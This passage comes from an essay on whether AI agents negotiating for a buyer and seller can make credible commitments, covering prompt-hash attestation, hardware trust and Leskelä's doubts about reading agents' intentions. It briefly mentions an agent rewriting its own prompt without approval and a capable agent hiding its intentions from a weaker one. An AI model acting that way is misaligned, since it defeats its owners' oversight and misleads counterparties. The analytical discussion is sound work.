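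This check would catch an agent that had rewritten its own prompt without approval. But it does not stop the owner from approving a new prompt after the seller refuses. The seller also cannot tell from the hash what the prompt says.

The counterpart must also trust the hardware. SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access to a server defeated the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia systems. She therefore has more reason to trust a report from a neutral company's data centre than one from a machine in the buyer's office.

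### Leskelä's doubts

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä asks whether advanced AI systems could make credible commitments to one another. Leskelä defines commitment ability as being able to make others expect the agent to do what it expects or genuinely intends to do. By this definition, an agent has commitment ability if it expects to walk away and convinces the seller that it will, even if its expectation is wrong. Leskelä recognises that agents may misjudge themselves but hopes that such errors will be too small to matter; self-deception, however, may make them large.

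Leskelä doubts that agents will be able to read one another easily. Large neural networks may be as opaque as brains, and researchers still do not fully understand the nervous system of a worm with only 302 neurons. A more capable agent may also be able to hide its intentions from a less capable one. A far more powerful arbitrator could perhaps examine both, but it might cost more than the agents would gain from trusting each other, especially in a small deal such as a buyer and seller dividing $4,000.

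Even if others could read an agent completely, it might have changed something elsewhere before they inspected it. For example, a seller may verify that a buyer's agent cannot pay more than $16,000 but not know that the buyer has given a second agent $18,000.

Leskelä also argues that threats may be harder to verify than offers to cooperate. Two parties who both gain from an agreement have reason to help each other check it, but the target of a threat may refuse to take part. The seller may not want to spend an afternoon verifying a cap that will cost her $2,000. If the buyer is already bound, she would rather know than lose the sale, but if he expects her not to check, he has less reason to bind himself. Simple automatic devices are an exception because the target can understand them with little effort. Easy attestation could help targets verify other threats too, and the seller would then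 have reason to doubt a limit that the buyer could easily prove but didn't.
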